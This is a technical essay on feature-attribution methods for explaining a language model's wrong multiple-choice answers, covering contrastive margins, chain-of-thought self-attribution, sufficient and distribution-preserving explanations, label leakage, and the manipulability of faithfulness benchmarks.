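Some methods produce scores without a sign. The gradient norm, for example, keeps only the size of the gradient, which can't be negative. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses norms for three targets: the logit of one token, the model's whole distribution over next tokens, and its confidence. It traces LLaMA-3.2's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". The scores show that the logits are sensitive to these words. Readers infer from their knowledge of American politics that "Columbia" makes "liberal" more likely rather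 than less.

In tests that removed high-scoring words, the distribution and confidence targets beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, so they are good targets for finding influential words. For the spoon question, however, the confidence target would show only which words affected the model's certainty, not whether the remaining probability went to C or to A.

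Signed scores also need a stated direction. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) subtracts the logit of the strongest rival from the logit of the reference answer, so after an error a positive score favours the correct answer. According to the study, this contrast works equally well when the model has answered incorrectly. The two tokens stay the same throughout each test because intervening on the model could otherwise change which rival is strongest, and that change alone would make the measured effect jump.

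### Probability as a target

The probability of B looks like a natural target, but its attribution mixes effects on B with effects on every other option. For any part u of the input, the gradient of the log-probability is

∂(ln p_B)/∂u = Σₖ pₖ × ∂(x_B − xₖ)/∂u

Explaining B's probability amounts to explaining a sum of B's margins over its rivals, each weighted by the rival's probability. If B has 70 percent, A has 25, D has 4 and C has 1, B's margin over A gets 25 times the weight of its margin over C, so the explanation would mostly cover why B beat A.

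Even with only two options, the sign of a score is ambiguous. In constructed model 3, the text of C lowers B's logit by 1, but it gets a positive score for B's probability because it lowers C's logit by 5. The margin also combines the two logits, but with fixed weights, and an analyst can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the attributions of x_B and x_C side by side.

Attribution scores for ln p_B also shrink as the model becomes more certain of B. When B and C are the only options, the gradient of ln p_B equals the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1 − p_B. For gradient times input, this changes the margin scores of constructed model 1 from −2, 6 and −3 to −0.54, 1.61 and −0.81. The scores of constructed model 2 become −0.005, 0.027 and −0.007. A heat map that scales its colours to the largest score hides this difference and shows only the relative sizes. *Elucidating the Design Space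 of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same factor for a different task, tracing predictions back to training documents, and recommends the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), to preserve the signal for confident predictions. With two options, the log-odds of B equal the margin.

The choice of method also matters more when the attribution explains a probability. The methods that agree on the constructed models' logits and margins disagree on ln p_B, because the softmax isn't additive. For ln p_B, the text of C in constructed model 1 scores −0.30 with leave-one-out, −0.81 with gradient times input and −1.14 with integrated gradients, whereas all three give −3 for the margin.

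Nguyen measured how much the choice matters in a real model. He explained the same generated tokens three times, using the logit, the log-probability and the probability, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's words by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the five highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
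| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Integrated gradients can rank the prompt's words differently for probability and log-probability, as in the last row, even though the two always put the possible outputs in the same order. At any single input, their gradients differ only by the factor p_B, which is the same for every word and so can't change the ranking. But integrated gradients averages over many inputs between the baseline and the prompt, and p_B varies across them.

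An analyst whose software offers only log-probabilities can still explain the margin by computing attributions for the log-probability of "B" and subtracting those for "C". This works for leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients, because with these methods the attribution of a difference is the difference of the attributions. The sum over all tokens in the softmax cancels, which leaves the attribution of x_B − x_C. The same subtraction works for the full texts of two options, although differences in length are a problem, as in any comparison of summed log-probabilities.

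### How contrastive explanations began

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced the margin as a target for language models because ordinary attributions were often unhelpful. They usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction. For example, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "from" matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well. When Yin and Neubig explained why the model wrote "barking" and not "crying", the explanation highlighted "dog". With "walking" as the alternative, it highlighted "stop".

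They adapted three methods: the gradient norm, gradient times input, and leave-one-out. For leave-one-out, the contrastive score of token i is

Sᵢ = [x_B − x_B(without i)] − [x_C − x_C(without i)]

or, in other words, the amount by which the margin falls when token i is blanked out.

Their first test used sentences in which a known word settles a point of grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". They checked how highly each method ranked the decisive word in 12 types of sentence, using GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Contrastive versions did better on average. For pronouns that had to match a person's gender, contrast raised GPT-2's score with gradient times input from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 means that the decisive word always ranked first. Contrast lowered the score in some cases where the decisive word came directly before the prediction,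 including a drop from 0.98 to 0.60 for one type of agreement between determiner and noun. Ordinary gradient times input tends to mark the preceding word, so it does well when that word is the decisive one.

The second test was a user study. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a text and two possible next words, usually with an explanation of GPT-2's prediction. They had to say which word GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. The model was right in half of the examples, so the students couldn't do well just by picking the correct word. Their 4,000 answers gave these percentages of correct guesses:

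| Explanation shown | All examples | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 |
| Gradient times input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 |
| Contrastive leave-one-out | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 |

Contrast improved overall accuracy by about one and a half points, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). The last column matters most here because it concerns errors. Guessing between two words gives 50 percent, and each figure in that column rests on about 400 answers, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so none clearly differs from guessing. The averages are higher with contrast, but Yin and Neubig found no significant effect on errors (p = 0.46) using a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs.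 The study gives little reason to think that contrastive explanations help people understand a model's mistakes.

However, the students rated 65 percent of the contrastive leave-one-out explanations as useful, compared with 47 percent of the ordinary ones. This gain was much larger than the improvement in the students' accuracy.

Contrastive attribution can still suggest what caused an error. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, Yin and Neubig often traced the choice to a gender-neutral name in the text, or to names and pronouns of the opposite gender. Finding these causes doesn't establish that the model considered the right pronoun almost as probable as the wrong one.

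One can compute a contrastive attribution for any alternative, however absurd. Yin and Neubig contrasted common words with 10,000 alternatives each to see which alternatives the model rules out on similar evidence. The alternatives to "man" included "fruit", "acid" and "smoke", each with its own set of scores. The alternative can also come from outside the model. When *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* examines a failure, it takes the better token from the failing model's ten most probable tokens if it can. Otherwise, it takes one from a stronger model's predictions, or the researchers supply one. A sensible-looking contrast between B and C is therefore no evidence that the model gave C serious weight.

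### Answers that follow written reasoning

Choosing the target becomes harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning is then part of its input. If that reasoning ends with "so the steam must be heating the handle", the model is nearly certain to answer B whatever the options were, and an attribution of the margin at that point will assign most of it to the model's own sentence.

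When a model's own earlier words get high scores, it is a mistake to conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. In one of his examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all preceding words can receive credit, the scores for "noir" concentrate on "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the English words can receive credit, "black" scores highest. In his more practical example, a summary contains an invented fact. A developer who sees high scores on the summary's earlier words may blame the model's way of writing and never check which part of the source document led to the error.

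The problem also affects models that reason about images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that methods which trace influence through only a few steps give high scores to the reasoning text and low scores to the relevant parts of the image, even though the reasoning drew on the image. The prompt can also directly affect late steps of the reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how the probability of each reasoning step depends on what came before, and finds signs that models refer back to the question in the middle and later stages.

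An analyst can keep the model's reasoning in the input unchanged and score only the words of the prompt. The scores then show the prompt's influence on the final letter given that reasoning, but leave out any influence that passed through the reasoning. If "metal" led the model to consider conduction and a later sentence dismissed conduction, "metal" may score close to zero.

Explaining the whole response avoids this gap. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response the model has already written, including its reasoning, once with the original prompt and once with the words of interest masked. The attribution explains the difference between the two sums by dividing it among the masked words. The method replaces each gradient inside the network with the average slope between the two runs, so that the signed scores add up exactly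 to the difference. A word's score is positive if the word made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

On HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages, the method found all the supporting facts in 85 percent of the examples for Qwen3-8B, compared with 75 percent for an earlier method called FlashTrace. The test ranked sentences by the sum of their words' positive scores, so it did not measure the accuracy of the negative scores, which should identify words that count against the response.

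Explaining the whole response also creates a new way to misread retained words. Suppose the model writes, "Option C has heat travelling through the metal, but the handle is above the tea, so it must be the steam." The words of option C in the prompt make the first part of this sentence much more likely because the model is repeating them. "Metal" would probably get a high positive score even though the response rejects C. Liang and colleagues' method can also explain the answer alone, but then the reasoning again comes between the prompt and the answer letter.

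It may be better to look at the answer before the reasoning has settled it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer immediately, both without any reasoning and after each sentence of it. Depending on the model, the answer was the same at every point in 50 to 68 percent of cases for multiple-choice questions, but in only 8 to 31 percent when the answer was a number. These percentages cover right and wrong answers together, so the figures for wrong answers alone could be quite different. If a model chooses B from the start and never changes, the analyst can explain the margin of that first answer, when the input doesn't yet contain any reasoning.

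The same procedure can track the margin. In an invented example, B leads C by 0.4 logits before any reasoning, which gives C a probability of 40 percent if no other options compete. After the sentence about steam, the margin is 5 and C has 0.7 percent. C goes from a strong candidate to a remote one, so anyone claiming that the model "still" found it plausible has to specify when. A brief lead for C along the way would be weaker evidence of plausibility. About twice per multiple-choice question, Qwen3-4B's answer changed for at most three sentences and then changed back, which Datta and colleagues attribute to local instability.

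Replacing a sentence and letting the model continue can test whether that sentence caused the rejection of C. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this by sampling 100 continuations and comparing their final answers with those that follow a sentence with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically ones in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step. This method tests the effect of the reasoning directly, but it requires generating many new responses. Its results also describe what the model tends to do from that point on, which may differ from what happened in the response being examined.

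### Stating the question with the scores

Nguyen's remedy for these confusions is that every attribution should come with what he calls an attribution contract, a statement of the question that the scores answer. For the spoon question, with reasoning before the answer, the contract could read as follows:

| Part of the contract | Entry for the spoon question |
|---|---|
| Score | Logit of "B" minus logit of "C" |
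| Held fixed | The model's written reasoning |
| Output | The answer letter |
| Process | The model writes one token at a time, reasoning first |
| Tokens that may receive credit | The words of the question and of the four options |

A test of the scores has to hold fixed whatever the attribution held fixed. Here, that means deleting high-scoring words from the question or the options, leaving the reasoning unchanged, and measuring the change in the margin. If the model generated new reasoning after each deletion, the change in the margin would also reflect the new reasoning, which the scores don't account for.

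Nguyen's main evidence for the proposal is that rankings change when a single entry changes. Besides comparing logits with probabilities, he varied which tokens could receive credit. When all tokens could receive it, 25 percent went to the question, 29 percent to the model's earlier output, 10 percent to the system prompt, and 36 percent to formatting tokens, especially the first token of the input, which tends to get high scores without carrying any content. When he held the earlier output fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the new ranking of the prompt's words correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists overlapped by 56 percent on average.

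These results show that the choices matter in the model he tested, but the effects may be larger or smaller in other models. The results come only from integrated gradients, applied to answers of at most 16 tokens. This was also the model whose scores failed to add up, so numerical error may explain part of the disagreement between rankings. None of the answers followed long written reasoning, so the 29 percent figure is probably a poor guide to models that write hundreds of tokens before choosing a letter.

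## What it means when an explanation keeps a token

When an explanation of the spoon answer is only a set of words, the significance of finding "metal" in it depends on what the method was designed to preserve as it discarded the other words.

### Removing words until the answer changes

Input reduction, the method tested in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, scores each word by how much the probability of the model's answer falls when that word is removed (leave-one-out). It deletes the word with the lowest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats for as long as the answer stays the same. Scores can be negative, so the first words deleted are those whose removal makes the model more confident in its answer. If the answer is B, these will include words that supported C.

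A model can therefore be more confident when given only the remaining words than when given the full input. A reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did" and the passage was left intact, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Crowd workers, by contrast, scored 80.6 on such questions with the full wording and 31.7 with the reduced wording. When they compared a reduced question with an equally short random selection of words from the original question, they preferred the reduced one only 54 percent of the time.

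The scores also change as the procedure deletes words. In one question about a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Whether a word survives can therefore depend on which words the procedure deleted earlier.

After the researchers retrained the model to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question, previously reduced to "did", was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Accuracy on full questions barely changed, from 77.4 to 78.0 percent. Which words remain therefore depends partly on how a model responds to fragments, which are unnatural inputs. These tests used small models built for single tasks, and today's language models may respond to fragments differently.

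*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applies input reduction to cases where BERT, an early language model, misjudges the sentiment of a text towards a named target. The procedure never deletes the target phrase, because the task makes no sense without it. For a multiple-choice question, the equivalent is to keep the question and reduce only the options, as the calculations below do.

### Sufficient sets and minimal sets

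Let x_S be the input with only the tokens in S kept and the rest blank. Then S is sufficient if

arg max p(y | x_S) = arg max p(y | x)

where the maximum runs over the possible answers y. In words, the kept tokens alone produce the same top answer as the full input. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. It has minimum size if no other sufficient set has fewer tokens, which is a stronger condition.

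*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a stricter notion, called a sufficient reason. It requires the answer to stay the same whatever values the other features take, not only when they are blank. Nobody can try every possible replacement for the missing words of a prompt, so analysts of language models usually just blank out or delete those words.

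One answer can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features, and in their example all are "yes". The first feature adds 1,000 points, each of the others adds 1, and the classifier accepts at 1,250 points or more. Every minimal sufficient set consists of the first feature and any 250 of the other 999, so there are more than 10²⁴⁰ of them. The 999 small features contribute equally, but each appears in only about a quarter of the sets. If a tool returns one set, that is no reason to think the small features in it mattered more than those left out.

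The same study considers a looser requirement, under which the answer only has to stay the same with probability δ when the features outside the explanation take random values. The first feature alone then meets a δ of 0.999999, so the 250 small features, which covered only extremely unlikely cases, drop out of the explanation.

If the contributions to the margin add up, as they do in our constructed models, a minimal sufficient set for B can't contain a word that favoured the rejected answer, C. Removing such a word would widen B's lead, so the smaller set would still be sufficient. Any word of C that appears in a minimal set for B must therefore have favoured B. Real networks aren't additive, and a word that works against B on its own can work for B in combination with others. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect the opposite of what the reader of the heat map concludes.

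### Preserving the answer or preserving the probabilities

Sufficiency concerns only the top answer. We call an explanation with this aim label-preserving. A distribution-preserving explanation also has to keep the probabilities of all the answers close to their original values. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(full, reduced) = Σₖ pₖ(full) × ln[pₖ(full) / pₖ(reduced)]

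The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An explanation is distribution-preserving if the divergence stays below a limit the analyst sets.

An example from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* shows the difference. With 0.977 confidence, a model judged that "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicted a sentence about a man and a woman dancing in the street. When the first sentence was reduced to "dancing", the model still answered "contradiction", but with 0.706 confidence. The combined probability of the two rejected labels rose from 2.3 to 29.4 percent, so the divergence is at least 0.26 nats, however that probability was split between them.

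In the three constructed models, we always keep the question and can delete the text of B, C, or both. If we delete both, C leads with 88 percent in every model, so the question alone isn't sufficient for B.

| Constructed model | Probability of C, full input | Without text of C | Without text of B | KL without text of C | KL without text of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.27 | 0.018 | 0.993 | 0.51 | 3.08 |
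| Model 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.993 | 0.005 | 4.98 |
| Model 3 | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Deleting C's text leaves B on top in every case, so a label-preserving explanation of constructed model 1 drops C's text, although C is a real rival there. In constructed model 3, C's text alone is also enough to keep B on top. That model has two minimal sets of equal size, one with only B's text and one with only C's. A method that happened to return the second would show the reader only the question and the text of C, the correct option, even though the model gives C a probability of 0.25%.

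The results change if the explanation has to preserve the distribution to within 0.1 nats:

| Constructed model | Probability of C | Label-preserving, minimal | Distribution-preserving, limit 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.27 | Text of B | Texts of B and C |
| Model 2 | 0.0025 | Text of B | Text of B |
| Model 3 | 0.0025 | Text of B or text of C | Texts of B and C |

This is better because the explanation now keeps C's text in constructed model 1 and drops it in constructed model 2. But it also keeps the text in constructed model 3, where the text rules C out. Without it, C's probability would rise from 0.25 to 12 percent, and the explanation would make B look less certain than it was.

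When an explanation keeps C's text, deleting that text and measuring the change in C's probability shows whether the text supported C or counted against it. In constructed model 1, the probability falls from 27 to 1.8 percent, so the text supported C. In constructed model 3, the probability rises, so the text counted against C.

There is also a mathematical reason to ask for both conditions. Suppose B and C are the only options and deleting C's text widens B's lead by Δ logits. Then

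KL(full, reduced) = p_C × Δ − ln[p_B(reduced) / p_B(full)]

where p_C is the probability of C on the full input. B's probability has gone up, so the second term only reduces the total, and the divergence can't exceed p_C × Δ. With Δ = 3, as in constructed models 1 and 2, a text can push the divergence over 0.1 nats only if C has a probability above 3.3 percent. No such bound applies to a text that counts against C, because deleting it can cause a large divergence however improbable C was.

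Retention is therefore evidence of residual plausibility only if the explanation had to preserve the distribution and the retained words support C. The strength of that evidence depends on the limit. At 0.12 nats, an explanation of constructed model 3 could omit either option's text, and at 0.6 nats, an explanation of constructed model 1 would omit the text of C. It also depends on the order of the distributions in the formula. Swapping full and reduced gives 0.24, 0.002 and 0.35 nats for deleting C's text in constructed models 1, 2 and 3, so the deletion then has a larger measured effect in model 3 than in model 1. With four options, an explanation may also keep a word of C because it affects A or D.

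The check of sign also requires the probability of C on the full input, which already shows how plausible C was.

### How explaining one answer hides the evidence for others

Scoring methods can omit the support for a rival answer in much the same way. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class the analyst asks about. Integrated gradients and the usual Shapley methods are examples. When an analyst uses such a method to explain B, words that favour C get low or negative scores, so a display of the top few percent leaves them out.

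Their medical example concerns a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital. Given the full discharge summary, which contains the words "denies chest pain", the model might predict a risk of 55 percent. If the explanation omits "denies", the model might predict 80 percent from the remaining text. These percentages are invented, but the same effect occurs in constructed model 1, where dropping the text of C raises B from 73 to 98 percent.

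The study proves three results about this effect, which it calls label leakage. First, if a method can use the true label to choose words, a small selection can predict that label better than the full input does, because the selection contains information that came from the label and not from the words. Second, a method whose scores depend only on the input can't do this on average. The third result is the relevant one for a model's mistakes, because it shows that a method that explains the predicted class can still make that class look more probable than it is on particular inputs.

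To look for leakage in practice, the researchers tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. They trained a separate evaluation model on randomly masked inputs so that it could predict from any part of an input. They gave this model the parts each method scored highest and measured how well it predicted the true label. When the methods explained the true label, the evaluation model predicted it better from many of the methods' selections than from the full input.

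Errors in the evaluation model could also produce such an excess. The researchers compared these methods with two of their own, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which score features by how well they preserve the whole distribution and so can't leak on average. The two new methods exceeded the full-input level only slightly and only on some datasets, which suggests that most of the other methods' larger excess was leakage.

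When the methods explained the predicted class instead, as they would for a mistake, the practical advantage of preserving the distribution was less clear. The table shows the best result of each kind, measured by the average log-likelihood of the true label over selections of all sizes. Values closer to zero are better.

| Data | Best distribution-preserving method | Best class-dependent method |
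|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.068 | −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | −1.400 | −1.443 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.618 | −0.614 |

The methods differed clearly only on the photographs. On text, the class-dependent methods did slightly better, but the task left little room for the methods to differ. Always predicting a 50 percent chance of readmission would score −0.693. The proofs are therefore stronger evidence against class-dependent explanations than these comparisons are.

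Scores that aim to preserve the distribution can also mislead if the reader treats them as a list of what to keep. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values for closeness to the full distribution. With the question kept, the text of C gets −0.78 in constructed model 1 and +1.05 in constructed model 3. The first score is negative because C's text moves the distribution far from the original when it is added before B's text. A display of only positive scores would omit C's text in model 1, where it supports a real rival, and show it in model 3, where it rules C out. Yet deleting C's text from the full input changes the distribution more in model 1. Jethani and colleagues also point out that no single ranking can guarantee the best set of every size. Two features may be perfect together and nearly useless apart, while a third is the best choice on its own.

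They also advise people who use a class-dependent method to look at the explanations for all the other classes, though they doubt that busy users will manage it. Doing so is feasible with four answer options, and explaining the margin covers B and C in one step.

### When the selection is a code

A further problem arises when a neural network learns to choose the words. Such methods train a selector, which sees the whole input and marks a few features, often together with a predictor, which sees only the marked features and has to name the answer. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises large selections:

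maximise the average of log q(y | selected features) − λ × (number of features selected)

Here q is the predictor's probability for the right label, and λ sets the price of each extra feature.

The two networks can meet this objective without explaining anything. For the spoon question, the selector could mark "metal" whenever it picks B and "Steam" whenever it picks C. The predictor could learn this code and predict the answer from the one marked word. "Metal" would then be part of the explanation of B only by convention, regardless of what the word means.

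Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the objective favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution selects at most one feature, whose position is enough to transmit the answer. In their demonstration, the method L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0 percent accuracy from one selected pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8 percent for a model with access to every pixel.

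They proposed a test, EVAL-X, which trains an independent evaluator on randomly masked inputs, so that it can't learn the selector's code, and then uses it to predict the label from the selected features. Given the single pixels L2X selected, the evaluator was right 11.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was right 75.0 percent of the time and the evaluator 54.0 percent. Their alternative method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks from the start. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8 percent with its own predictor and 86.7 percent with the evaluator.

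Learned selections can also leave out an important feature when it determines which other features are relevant. In patients with chest pain, for example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A jointly trained selector can mark the scan for patients with one blood result and the X-ray for those with the other. The predictor can then recover the blood result from that choice, so the selector never has to mark the test itself. On artificial data with one such determining feature, the jointly trained methods selected it in 24 to 62 percent of cases, whereas REAL-X always did. In the spoon question, "steel" could be such a feature, because it makes conduction the relevant process. Its absence from a learned selection wouldn't show that the model didn't use it.

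There is some evidence of coding in text models. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes classifiers that first select words and then predict from them. The researchers tried to recover the classifiers' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For news articles on four topics, they succeeded 35 to 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the classifiers used the positions. Relevant words may tend to occur in different places for different topics.

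Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, later defined the problem generally in terms of conditional dependence. An explanation encodes the answer if the choice of which inputs to show carries information about the label beyond what the shown inputs contain. They also report a task on which explanations generated by a large language model encode the answer. The concern therefore applies when someone asks a chatbot to list the words behind its answer, as well as to specially trained selectors.

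### Tests that a bad explanation can pass

A reader might have more reason to trust a retained word if a test could certify that the explanation is faithful. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily explanations can score higher on existing tests without being any better.

They first examine two widely used scores. Both compare the model's confidence in its answer ŷ before and after masking, where e is the explanation and x∖e is everything else:

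sufficiency = p(ŷ | e) − p(ŷ | x)

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖e)

Higher values count as better for both scores, so an explanation gets a better sufficiency score when it makes the answer look more certain than it was. In constructed model 1, keeping the question and the text of B scores +0.25 because it hides the support for C. The same selection scores −0.12 in constructed model 3, although it changes the distribution much less. An analyst who chose explanations by this score would systematically lose the evidence for close rival answers.

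The scores are also easy to manipulate. Hsia and colleagues gave a film-review classifier a detector that recognised whether an input was a full review, an explanation alone, or a review with its explanation removed. Full reviews went to the original classifier. For the other two, the system returned whatever confidence would raise the scores. One method's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although its explanations and the classifier's predictions on full reviews had not changed. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method had scored without manipulation.

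This shows that the scores measure a model's behaviour on fragments, which can differ completely from its behaviour on full texts. It doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because no ordinary model contains such a detector.

EVAL-X's failure is closer to the problem of retained words. Hsia and colleagues built explanations from the predicted label, without checking which words the classifier had used. If the classifier called a review positive, they returned the words in it that were most typical of positive reviews in the training data. With ten words per review, the EVAL-X evaluator predicted the right label 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for the original classifier. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as caught only if the drop is more than ten points, so the ten-word explanations passed. With 100 words there was almost no drop. With one word, accuracy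 fell to 61.5 percent, so the test still catches some very short explanations of this kind. But someone with access to the evaluator can get past the test even with one word, by searching each review for a word that makes the evaluator give the desired label.

The ten-word explanations passed EVAL-X because their words predict the label. EVAL-X tests whether the selected words are informative about the right answer in the data, and it doesn't use the model under study. "Travels" and "metal" could easily pass such a test as indicators of a correct answer about heat, but we still wouldn't know whether the model that chose B had used them.

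### Asking which words count for the correct answer

Instead of explaining B and looking for traces of C, an analyst can ask the model directly which words it would treat as grounds for C. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* proposes a procedure for this, called contrastive highlights. It works as follows when the model has given a wrong answer:

1. The user picks an alternative answer, such as the correct one.
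2. The user marks words h that should support this alternative.
3. The model classifies the text with only h visible. If it doesn't give the alternative, it doesn't treat h as sufficient grounds for it.
4. If it does give the alternative, a search finds the smallest addition to h that brings back the original answer.

The procedure can also run without a user choosing the words, by starting from the longest selection that yields the alternative. The addition found in step 4 then contains words that are enough to change the decision.

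The researchers tested this on errors made by a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics, using the correct topic as the alternative. The model classified an article headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as science and technology, but the correct topic was business. Given only the body of the article, it answered correctly. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought the error back. This helps developers by pointing to a few words that may have caused the mistake. The researchers had also trained the model on texts with random words hidden, so partial articles weren't entirely unlike its training data.

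The evidence is a few chosen examples, and it doesn't measure how often the method finds the real cause of an error. It also doesn't show how plausible "business" was to the model given the full article. The model chose this correct topic on a different input, and the topic's probability on the original input could have been 40 percent or 0.4 percent.

The constructed models show this limit. When only the question and the text of C are visible, C has a probability of 99.3 percent in models 1 and 2, and 12 percent in model 3. The procedure correctly shows that model 3 doesn't treat C's text as grounds for C. But it gives the same result for models 1 and 2. Adding the text of B restores the wrong answer in both, although C is about a hundred times as probable in model 1 as in model 2.

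The analyst should also run the model with no words marked. In the constructed models, the question alone gives C a probability of 88 percent, so a text with no effect would pass step 3. From that baseline, the text of C raises C's probability by 11 percentage points in models 1 and 2 and lowers it by 76 in model 3.

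## Checking whether the method would mark those words anyway

A score can have the right target and the right sign and still be an artefact. Attribution methods tend to favour certain places in a prompt and certain kinds of word, so "metal" might get a high score whatever the model made of option C. Seven controls can reveal this:

| Control | Artefact it detects | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
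| Compare the correct option with the remaining options in the same question | The method keeps words from any rejected option | Words from A and D survive about as often as words from C |
| Compare errors with correctly answered questions | The method keeps rejected options' words even when all of them are wrong | Rejected options survive about as often when the model was right |
| Reorder the options | Preference for a place in the prompt | High scores stay in third place when C's text moves |
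| Swap in text matched for length and word frequency | Preference for long options or certain kinds of word | The new text scores as high as the old |
| Explain a different answer | The map hardly depends on the answer | The maps for A, B, C and D look alike |
| Randomise the model's weights | The map hardly depends on what the model learned | The map stays nearly the same |
| Repeat with a second method and another baseline | A peculiarity of one method or one reference input | "Metal" drops out of the explanation |

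### The correct option against the remaining options

The remaining options are the most useful control because they share the prompt with the correct option and the model rejected them too. Suppose an analyst explains 200 errors on four-option questions, and counts an option as kept if the retained tokens include a word that occurs only in that option. (All the numbers in this test are invented.) The explanations keep the correct option in 120 cases, or 60 percent. They also keep 220 of the 400 remaining options, or 55 percent. If all 600 outcomes were independent, the gap of 5 points would have a standard error of

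√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

The outcomes aren't independent, however. If an explanation keeps only five tokens, a word from A can take the place of a word from C. Some prompts also lead the method to keep words from every option, and others from none. A permutation test within each question accounts for both. It keeps the explanations fixed, randomly picks one of the three rejected options in each question to treat as the correct one, and recalculates the gap over all 200 questions. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of random gaps at least as large as the real one.

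The result can depend on a pattern that the totals hide. Both columns below have the same totals, 120 and 220:

| Rejected options kept in a question | Questions, even pattern | Questions, clustered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| One | 60 | 40 |
| Two | 140 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 100 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the clustered pattern, 160 questions can't show whether the explanation favors the correct option, because it kept all three rejected options or none. In the other 40, it kept exactly one, which was the correct option 20 times, compared with about 13 expected by chance. A test using the simple standard error would not have detected this excess.

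The permutation test assumes that, without a real effect, the correct option is as likely to be kept as the other two. This assumption fails if correct options tend to be longer. If every word had an independent 10 percent chance of being kept, the explanation would keep at least one word from 47 percent of six-word options and 61 percent of nine-word options, so three extra words could produce a gap of 14 points. The analyst can restrict the test to options of similar length, or compare the share of each option's words that the explanation keeps.

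The second control measures how often the method keeps rejected options when the model is right. If that figure is also around 55 percent, keeping a rejected option in an error needs no special explanation. The fairest comparison for the correct option in an error is the most probable rejected option in a correctly answered question, since both were runners-up or close to it. The two groups of questions should also have similar margins and prompt lengths, though they may still differ in other ways. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that models are much more accurate on questions they can answer from the options alone, so errors will include fewer such questions.

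### Preferences for places and words

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six attribution methods on data where no word should stand out. They trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so the models performed at about chance level. They then recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each of 1,000 test sequences and measured how far these positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

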